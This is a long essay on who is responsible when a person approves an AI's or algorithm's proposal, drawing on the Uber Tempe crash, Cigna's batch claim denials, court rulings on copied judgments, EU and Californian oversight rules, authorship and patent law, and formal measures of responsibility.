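On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and she could brake or steer at any moment. But she had no say in how the software recognised people, or in Uber's decision to disable the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Elish notes that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

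Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report in November 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

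The Board also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, and no one else was convicted.

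Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who needed a better gauge, she could have seen the danger by looking up. The car's failure to brake didn't reflect anything she wanted, and she didn't know about it until it was too late. She is still at fault because it was her job to notice, but her fault doesn't cancel Uber's. Frankfurt's example of two people switching on the same light suggests that one person can be fully responsible without reducing another's responsibility.

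Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, offer a way to judge when it is fair to blame someone for not stopping a machine. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that people who oversee AI agents need four things: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Vasquez could see the road and brake, but a safety driver whose employer hadn't told her that the software made no allowance for people crossing mid-road would lack some of the knowledge she needed.

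### 1.2 seconds per denial

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had the authority to decide claims but apparently exercised little judgement. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that these doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

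Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's medical directors, who could deny a whole batch with an electronic signature, without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Another Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at 1.2 seconds each would take about 40 hours.

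Cigna (2023) said that such reports misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. According to Cigna, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. It applies only after patients have been treated, and doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said that PxDx involves no AI or algorithms and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

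The 94% figure doesn't answer the main complaint, which is about the claims PxDx didn't pay. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told Rucker and colleagues that these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list's output as easily as a language model's.

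Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the PxDx algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge disagreed, holding that the plan didn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims PxDx hadn't processed, but he let some of the others continue suing for breach of duty and unfair competition.

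That ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether Cigna had done wrong. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action, and that the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

The people who wrote the list did exercise judgement about these denials. They decided, for example, which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, and Cigna counts more than 200 such diagnoses. A doctor who signed a batch unread had made no judgement about any patient in it, so the denials were hardly her own in the sense of expressing her medical opinion. But she can't use that as a defence, because by signing she let patients believe that a doctor had considered their claims, and their complaint is that she hadn't.

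The case also shows that blame can extend beyond the person closest to the decision. The reporters named individual doctors, but the patients sued the company.

### Could nobody be to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry, that there may be nobody who can properly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People usually hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible because one of them could predict and control the machine. If its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it was built, perhaps neither could. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could commit an atrocity for which it would be unjust to blame the programmer, the commander or the weapon.

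Suppose Ana's AI has learned, from past grants, to trust clinics that publish detailed accounts, and a fraudster publishes very detailed false accounts. The AI's designers didn't foresee this. Ana checked everything a careful trustee would check before she approved the grant, but the money was still lost.

Money was lost, but it isn't clear that there is also a gap in responsibility. Foundations lost grant money to skilled fraudsters long before AI, and sometimes nobody was at fault except the fraudster. A gap is more troubling if people knew that nobody could predict the system and used it anyway, but then they can be blamed for using it. Walton also cites Daniel Tigard, who thinks that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases, and Peter Königs, who argues that the supposed harms of a gap are overstated.

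The same accident can lead to both too little blame and too much. When it is hard to say who was responsible, people may blame whoever was closest, and Elish thinks this is how operators end up taking the blame.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that responsibility gaps can be avoided by keeping systems under "meaningful human control". They set two conditions:

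- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. If Ana's clinic stopped treating people without insurance, and that was a reason not to fund it, the AI should stop proposing it.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed it or use it, who has an appropriate moral understanding of it.

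These conditions require much more than a person who can press a button. The Uber car failed the first condition because a woman crossing the road is a reason to brake wherever she crosses. Whether it met the second depends on whether anyone at Uber properly understood what the company was asking one safety driver to make up for.

But the conditions are less useful for determining whose decision it was. The person who satisfies the tracing condition could be an engineer Ana has never met, so her foundation's AI could be under meaningful human control even if she approved its drafts unread. PxDx would probably meet the tracing condition through the people who wrote the list, whatever the doctors did. It is less clear whether PxDx tracks the right reasons, because a patient may need a test for a reason that appears only in the unopened file.

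### A standard that nobody judged

Walton argues that a system can meet both conditions and still leave an "answerability gap". The recruiter's applicant-ranking system can meet both, since it follows the firm's stated reasons and people at the firm understand how it works. But nobody decided that its standard was the right one for this job. Control concerns how the system operates, and Walton thinks someone must also have judged the standard that turns its output into a decision.

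Walton uses "answerable" in a demanding sense. The recruiter is answerable in the ordinary sense, because people can properly ask for her reasons, but she made no judgement that she could honestly report in reply. Unlike Elish's operators, who had too little control, she has plenty, yet she takes the blame for a judgement that nobody made.

A defender of meaningful human control can reply that if the definition is biased, the system isn't tracking the relevant moral reasons, so it already fails the theory's test. Walton answers with a system that sorts customer-support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Everyone accepts its definition of escalation, and both conditions for meaningful human control hold, yet the operator may follow the order without deciding how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. The example shows that control and judgement are different, but it is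 less convincing as a case of something going wrong, because it is hard to say who could complain about a sound standard that nobody examined.

The argument is stronger when the standard causes the harm. Suppose the AI ranked clinics by patients treated per dollar. The board bought the software without discussing that standard, and Ana never questioned it. Her clinic then treated a record number of patients in four-minute appointments and missed several cancers. Walton predicts that blame in such cases will run "downhill" to the person closest to the decision and easiest to replace. The board could then dismiss Ana, appoint another trustee and keep the same standard.

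Cigna's case is different by Walton's test because people at the company chose the list. If only the doctors were blamed, the blame would be misallocated, but there would be no answerability gap. Ana also bears some blame, since she could have asked why the AI preferred this clinic. But the board had more time to ask, and it had the power to change the reason for the AI's preference.

### Full blame and little credit

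Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use AI to produce something good may deserve little credit, because they contributed little skill or effort, but may still deserve full blame if what they produce is harmful, because carelessness is enough for blame. If they are right, there may be no single fact about whose decision the grant was, since such a fact should settle both who deserves credit when it goes well and who deserves blame when it goes badly.

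So Ana can't take much credit for finding the clinic if it does well. But if it fails because of debts listed on page three of a draft she only skimmed, she can't pass the blame to the AI that found it.

It can be fair to blame Ana for the collapse without crediting her for finding the clinic, because that credit belongs to whoever did the searching, while her job was to check the proposal. She deserves credit for checking carefully just as she deserves blame for skimming, though she may rarely get that credit because people don't notice the failures she prevents. "Full" blame is also too much if the foundation gave her forty drafts and one evening to read them.

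The board therefore has to ask separately who found the clinic, whose values the grant expressed, who owes an explanation, and who failed to do something they should have done, because no single answer to "Whose decision was it?" settles all four. If Ana skimmed the draft, she is to blame for missing the debts, even though the grant was the AI's idea and she had formed no view of it. If she spent a week on the accounts and the clinic's director had forged them, the choice of $80,000 over $20,000 was as much her own as any she has made, but the bankruptcy isn't her fault.

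## What do courts and professions require of a person who signs another's draft?

Ana's board can ask several questions about the grant, but courts and professional bodies usually have to settle on one answer, such as whether an order is valid or whether a name goes on a paper. They faced this problem long before AI, because officials sign what their staff write, judges copy from lawyers, and professors put their names on work done in their laboratories.

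### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order limiting what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence or their arguments and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The law required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear".

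The Secretary didn't have to attend the hearing, and assistants could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified his findings. The court objected that an Acting Secretary had heard the arguments but left responsibility for the order to the Secretary, who hadn't heard them. If the Acting Secretary had also made the order, the only issue would have been delegation. Ana's foundation would divide the work just as badly if the AI read the clinic's accounts and she signed without considering them.

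The court sent the case back to find out what the Secretary had done, and he answered candidly. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had sampled it to get the general sense, taken the agents' written arguments home to read, and discussed the case with his officials. The officials had drafted 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few rates. He testified that the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff.

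That is a fair description of what Ana does with a draft. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, but it still struck down the order. The officials who drafted the findings had also argued the government's side and had discussed the draft with him privately, while the agents had no chance to contest it before it was final. When the court refused to rehear the case a month later, it added that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence. The two passages are somewhat hard to reconcile, and they leave unclear whether a careful reaction to someone else's findings would have been enough if the procedure had been fair.

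The dispute returned to court again after the Secretary reset the rates for the same years. A lower court let the agents question him at length about how he had studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, because such questioning of a judge would destroy judicial responsibility and officials deserve the same respect. Later rulings allow officials to be questioned about their decisions only in exceptional cases, such as when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

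So American law requires the official to think, but rarely lets anyone ask whether he did. Courts have to rely on evidence such as the record and his stated reasons. Ana's board can question her as its trustee, because the 1941 rule only protects officials from questioning by the people suing them. The board can also check how long she had the file open. In Cigna's case, it was clear without questioning the doctors that 1.2 seconds was too short to consider a patient.

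### Judges who copy

A judge who copies one side's text leaves better evidence than an official who signs a memo, because anyone can compare the ruling with that text. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge concluded that a city had turned a woman down for a job because of her sex, then asked her lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that even copied findings are the trial court's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

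The judge in that case had done much more than sign. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on the subject, reproduces the court's account. He set out his essential findings in a memorandum before the lawyer wrote anything, let the city respond at length, and issued a final version that differed considerably from the draft. He had therefore formed a view before he saw the text, whereas Ana sees the text first. A less careful judge in Maine asked only the winning side for a draft and gave no hint of his reasons, although the evidence was long and conflicting. Maine's highest court set the judgment aside in 1983 because the lawyer could not have worked out what the judge was thinking.

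Some courts are stricter about opinions, which explain why the judge reached the result, than about findings, which state what happened. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to accept an opinion copied almost verbatim from the winning side's proposed opinion. It described opinions as "tangible proof" that a judge has wrestled with the arguments. The distinction makes sense because two people can agree on a fact no matter who wrote it down, but a lawyer's account of why the judge should rule for her client may not be why the judge did. Similarly, if Ana files the AI's covering letter as her own reasons, she may mislead the board even if every fact in it is correct.

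Editing a draft doesn't prove that the signer weighed it. In *Andre v. Bendix Corp.* (1985), the trial judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including its spelling mistakes. His decision cited numbered "Facts" that appeared only in a different document. He had also made about 94 changes, from corrected typing errors to whole paragraphs added or deleted. The appeals court said these changes made it certain that he had read the brief, but it still judged his findings inadequate. By the same reasoning, a few corrections from Ana would show only that she had opened the draft.

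The Supreme Court of Canada set a general test in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). A child had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge found the hospital and its staff negligent. Of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons, 321 came almost word for word from the family's submissions. The court called copying a long-standing and accepted practice. It would set aside a judgment for copying only if the copying would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge "did not put his or her mind to" the issues and decide them independently. The court found that the trial judge had met this test, partly because he had rejected some of the family's claims, but it overturned most of his findings of liability for other reasons.

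This test avoids the difficulty in the *Morgan* cases, since a reasonable observer can apply it without questioning the judge. But it presumes that judges do their duty unless the losing side proves otherwise. A judge who agreed with every word of a good draft after careful thought would look much the same as one who hadn't read it, so the presumption favours both. There is little reason to extend it to a trustee who works through forty drafts in an evening, since trustees lack a judge's training and duty to hear both sides.

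In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI-generated errors. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, which refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit, contained invented quotations. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named people who weren't parties to the case. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley, which he published that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

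These orders had full legal force until the judges withdrew them, although by the judges' own accounts nobody had properly reviewed them. The courts in the older cases also assumed a protection that was missing here. When a lawyer drafts findings, the other side knows who wrote them and can often object before the judge signs, but nobody outside the judges' offices saw the AI drafts until they were public. The judges explained what went wrong because a senator asked, and the litigants could not have made them do so.

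### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian court had to decide whether a letter that nobody had read before it was sent could be a decision. In 2014 a taxpayer called Pintarich, who owed a large sum including interest, asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer program, which generated a letter from a template, and the letter went out without the official seeing it. It said that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included the interest. Pintarich paid it. The office then told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

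In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter, so there was no decision to cancel the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision must keep up with technology, because computers increasingly make complex decisions without any human mental process. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an office could send someone what looks like a decision and later disown it because of what an official had or hadn't thought, which the recipient has no way of knowing.

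The majority's view describes the official better. He hadn't decided to cancel the interest, just as Ana didn't decide to support a particular clinic when she cleared forty drafts unread. But as a rule for institutions, it oddly binds an office to fewer of its letters the less the office thinks about them. Agency law avoids this by binding people who ratify an act knowing they lack the facts. Kerr's approach avoids it for taxpayers too, but it calls something a decision when nobody made up their mind.

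### When is a decision automated?

Newer laws instead give rights to the people affected when a machine makes a decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for a human to intervene.

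It seems that an organisation could avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person click to approve them. European data-protection regulators tried to prevent this with guidelines requiring that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

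The SCHUFA ruling places the decision at the point where the proposal is produced rather than where it is approved. If Ana's foundation helped individual patients in Germany and she nearly always followed the AI's recommendations, the AI's output might count as the decision, even though nothing happened without her approval. That fits the coin-flip trial, in which analysts usually ended up with whatever the agent preferred. But frequent agreement is an imperfect sign that the AI made the decision, because a lender who examined every file and found the scores excellent would also follow them almost every time.

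Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the conditions for oversight. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for public benefits, so an AI that recommends grants to clinics would probably fall outside it. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
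- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watch list, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) gives the new deadline for most global companies as December 2027 and complains that nobody has explained how to comply. One article of the law requires companies to build systems that a person could override, and another requires the companies that use them to appoint someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. Even once both apply, they cannot ensure that this person thinks about a particular case.

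California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, focus more on what the reviewer does. They give people rights over technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. These duties don't apply if there is "human involvement", which requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

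Ana could meet the first two parts by reading the draft properly and ringing the clinic. The third is harder to apply to her, because she can make the decision but can't change what it contains. If she concludes that $50,000 is right, she has no authority to act on her own analysis. The regulations don't cover her foundation's grants to clinics, because these aren't decisions about consumers. But there would be the same doubt about whether a landlord or an employer met the third part if their staff could only approve or reject a proposal.

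Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveyed other American laws and found that the weakest, such as a Virginia law on criminal justice decisions, require only some kind of human involvement. Khan warns that under some of these laws even a cursory review can become an escape clause. A stronger group of bills would let workers reject, modify or override a system's output, which amounts to an amendment right. An earlier version of one California bill would also have banned performance targets that push workers into accepting recommendations. Another California bill, on hiring and firing, would require the reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker. Of these proposals, it comes closest to making Ana draw up her own list before she opens the draft. Texas avoids the problem of token review by banning algorithms from denying healthcare benefits.

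### Approval without authorship

None of these rules requires the person who approves to have written anything. Rules about authorship do, and they treat approval as a small part of it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data.
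2. Drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the version to be published.
4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Under the ICMJE's authorship rules, a head of department who reads a paper, agrees with it and signs it has given final approval, but she isn't an author. The rules exist partly because senior researchers used to collect credit for papers to which they had added only their names. Not every author has to write, since critical review can take the place of drafting. The ICMJE says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the work. If an AI conceived, carried out and wrote up a study, and a person only approved the paper, it would have no author under these rules.

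In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output of current AI systems to make her its author. Revising the prompt repeatedly doesn't change this, because each revision in effect rolls the dice again. The Office also explicitly rejected ratification as a route to copyright, saying that when a user picks the result she likes best, her choice reflects her "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" rather than her own authorship.

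A person can still hold copyright in what she adds to AI-generated work. This can include her own text or drawing if it remains visible in the output, her creative changes, and her creative selection or arrangement of several AI-generated pieces. In early 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made from many AI-generated parts, because its maker had selected and arranged them. If Ana rewrites half of the AI's covering letter, she may have copyright in her half. But that copyright is little evidence of whose decision the grant was, because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea. A trustee can decide on a grant entirely by herself and still send a form letter she didn't write.

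Patent law comes closer to the dispute about origination because it is concerned with ideas. Under American law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Building it afterwards does not make someone an inventor. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. It borrowed a test for joint inventors, under which each person's contribution must be significant compared with the whole invention. Merely recognising that an AI's output was useful, or owning or supervising the AI, would not necessarily be enough.

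The Office replaced that guidance in November 2025. The new version treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, so the test for dividing an invention among joint inventors doesn't apply when one person works with an AI. The only issue is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. This is simpler, but it doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a chemist first sees a complete new drug in an AI's output and understands it at once. She then has a definite idea of the drug in her mind. But she plainly wouldn't be the inventor if a colleague had shown it to her, and calling the AI a tool doesn't explain why she should be the inventor when the drug comes from an AI.

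### A law that ChatGPT wrote

Legislators also approve texts they didn't write. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted from a 49-word prompt. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed this only afterwards, and said the proposal would not have reached a vote if he had told people earlier. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, use the case to ask whether a text can be law if nobody intended what it says.

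Many legal philosophers think that making law requires an intention. Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three: to make a law of some kind, to make one with particular content, and to change how people behave. Rosário's prompt expressed the first and third. But ChatGPT produced the wording, and Rabanos and Spaić argue that ChatGPT has no intentions, so they find no intention behind the content.

They still think the ordinance is law, and they would say the same of a text that an AI produced without any prompt. They combine three ideas. An object can be an artefact of a certain kind because people use it that way, whatever its maker intended. A text can get its force from the procedure that labels it "law", as the Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona held. Readers can also give a text meaning without discovering what its author meant.

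The paper illustrates this with a tribe that finds a book of rules, adopts it at a meeting and lives by it. Someone later discovers that the text came from a thousand cats walking on typewriters, with a person picking out the passages that made sense. He announces that the tribe has no law. According to the paper, he is wrong because the book works as law for the people who use it.

He does seem to be wrong, but the example also fits the ratification view. The tribe read the book and decided to adopt it, and Porto Alegre's council voted on a finished text. The paper discusses Francesca Poggi's distinction between intending to approve a particular text and intending to create a particular rule. The councillors could have had the first intention, so the case is better evidence that lawmakers needn't write their own laws than that they needn't intend anything. The paper's claim is bolder when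 applied to an AI that makes rules without anybody's approval. In that case, only the habit of obeying the rules would make them law.

A text can therefore bind a whole city without expressing the views of anyone who voted for it, though the people involved can still be blamed. In the same year, a Massachusetts senator drafted a bill with ChatGPT's help and included a line attributing any errors to its human authors.

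### What each test demands

| Test | Knowledge | Independent thought | Power to change | Contribution to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* (1936) | The evidence and arguments | Yes | Assumed | None |
| Copied judgments (*Anderson*, *Cojocaru*) | The facts, arguments and issues | Yes, but courts presume it | Assumed | None, though changes are useful evidence |
| *Pintarich*, majority | Not specified | Yes, a conclusion | Not specified | None |
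| GDPR, Article 22 | The relevant data | Yes, without drawing strongly on a score | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits and output | Must be possible | Yes, or at least to override | None |
| California | The output and other relevant information | Yes | Yes | None |
| ICMJE | Enough to answer for the work | Yes | Yes, through drafting or critical review | Substantial |
| US copyright | Not specified | Some creativity | Counts only if used creatively | Original expression |
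| US patents | The complete invention | Yes, conception | Not specified | The inventive idea |

The last three tests are the only ones that require a contribution to the content, and the only ones used to assign credit or property. Copyright and patents reward people for adding something new, so giving them to whoever approved the result would reward the wrong act. Medical journals list authors partly so that readers know who did the research. Ana would fail all three tests for the AI's draft, but she isn't claiming credit or ownership.

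The other tests protect the people affected by a decision. The livestock agents wanted someone with power over their fees to consider their evidence. If the Secretary hadn't looked at that evidence, typing the findings himself would have made no difference to them. Similarly, a clinic that Ana turns down has good reason to care whether she read its application, but much less reason to care who wrote the rejection letter.

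## How large must the human contribution be?

Courts and journals have to answer yes or no, but Ana can contribute more or less to a grant. She might read one page of the draft or all twelve, and question its figures or take them on trust. Ownership might come in degrees, so that one grant is mostly hers and another only slightly. Or there might be a minimum contribution below which a decision isn't hers at all.

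Human contribution could come in degrees and still have to reach a threshold before the decision counts as one's own. The amount of alcohol in a driver's blood comes in degrees, yet the law sets a limit. In most of the United States the limit is 0.08% for car drivers and 0.04% for drivers of large commercial vehicles, which can do more damage. The legal philosopher Michael Moore makes a similar suggestion about legal liability. He thinks causation comes in degrees, so the law can "draw the line for liability somewhere on the scale of causal contribution" (quoted in Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025, *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*).

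The foundation could likewise let Ana approve a $200 grant after a glance but require a full reading for $80,000. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that AI companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people. Its examples are decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong, such as releasing a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. But a glance puts equally little of Ana's judgement into either grant, even though the larger sum gives other people more reason to demand a full reading.

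Anyone who wants to set a threshold also needs something to measure. Some proposals measure causes, and others measure information.

### How close was the vote?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on one person. Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote mattered, because the candidate would also have won 10–1. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and then each remaining vote would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern call the smallest number of changes needed *k*, and define a person's degree of responsibility as

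1/(*k* + 1)

Anyone whose action wasn't a cause of the outcome gets 0. The same formula applies to Ana's grant:

| Case | *k* | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A voter in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| A voter on the winning side, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana, when the draft needs her approval | 0 | 1 |
| The AI that wrote the draft | 0 | 1 |
| One of five trustees who all approve, when three are enough | 2 | 1/3 |

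Ana and the AI each get 1, because the clinic would not have received $80,000 if either the draft or her approval had been missing. The figures aren't shares of a whole, so they needn't add up to 1.

Ana's degree of responsibility is 1 whether she spent a week on the clinic's accounts or never opened the draft. If four other trustees approve the grant with her, it falls to 1/3, even if she is the only one who read the draft. The measure also may not reflect large differences in power. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter with one vote who sides with another who controls 1,000 can have a degree of 1/2 if the larger voter could have split those votes evenly.

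Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, that depends on what people believed. It is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given the situations she thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

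This measure doesn't usefully distinguish a careful trustee from a careless one, since it can assign the careful one equal or greater blame. Suppose page three of the draft lists debts that make the clinic 40% likely to fail. A trustee who reads that page and approves anyway has a degree of blame of 0.4 if the money is lost. A trustee who never opens the draft, and assumes that about 5% of clinics fail, has only 0.05. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more in law. By that standard, both trustees have a degree of blame of 0.4. Chockler and Halpern also acknowledge that moral questions involve intentions and alternatives, which their definitions leave out.

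### Shares of a joint cause

Causing something may be all or nothing even if people contribute to it unequally. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, compares causing something to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around a trunk, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she contributed more if her arms are longer. Similarly, nobody can author a book "a lot", but someone can contribute a lot to its authoring by supplying most of the ideas.

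Kaiserman measures a contribution by how likely each cause made the outcome on its own, compared with the other causes. For two causes, Ana's share is

P(grant | approval) / [P(grant | approval) + P(grant | draft)]

Here P(grant | draft) is the chance that the clinic gets the money once the AI has proposed the grant, which is the chance that Ana approves it. P(grant | approval) is the chance that the clinic gets the money if all we know is that Ana approved today's draft. If she is equally likely to approve any draft, this is the chance that the AI proposed this grant.

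| Ana's share | The AI had a 20% chance of proposing this grant | The AI had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| She approves 97% of drafts | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| She approves 61% of drafts | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A more selective trustee gets a larger share, which seems right, but she would get the same share if she rejected 39% of drafts at random. Her share also more than doubles when the AI becomes more predictable, even though she does nothing differently, because her approval then comes closer to guaranteeing this particular grant.

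Other measures of causal contribution give different answers. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* compares two ingredients in a dish. The dish contains far more black beans than cilantro, but the cook could replace only the beans. The AI's draft resembles the beans, since it supplies nearly all the content of the grant but another system could have written something similar. Ana's approval is one click, but the grant can't go ahead without it.

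Baron and colleagues think this makes a single scale of causation pointless. They imagine that one author of their paper had the idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. The others may owe the first author the most gratitude and still expect her to do the rewriting. If hours, ideas or negligence matter for some purpose, people can compare those directly instead of asking who did more "causing".

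A threshold for Ana must therefore specify which kind of contribution counts. Hours and words are easy to count, but she could spend an afternoon correcting the AI's commas without changing what it proposes.

### How much information is in a yes?

Information theory measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Ana approves a proportion *p* of drafts, the average information in her answer, called its entropy, is

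H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts and 61% of plans. Those rates give:

- At 97%: 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.19 bits
- At 61%: 0.61 × 0.71 + 0.39 × 1.36 ≈ 0.96 bits

At 97%, a yes carries only about 0.04 bits because everyone expects it, while a no carries about 5.

These averages are upper limits on how much information the answer adds to the proposal. If Ana approves every draft up to $100,000 and rejects the rest, anyone who knows her rule can work out her answer from the draft, so the answer adds no information. If she instead tosses a coin weighted to approve 61% of drafts, her answer has an entropy of 0.96 bits, but none of that information reflects what she thinks of the grant.

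A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, while choosing one organisation from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten. So if owning a decision required contributing several bits, nobody could own one by approving or rejecting a single proposal.

### Shares of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy to calculate a person's share of responsibility for what a human-machine system does. In its simplest form, the share is

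H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome, and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the recommendation.

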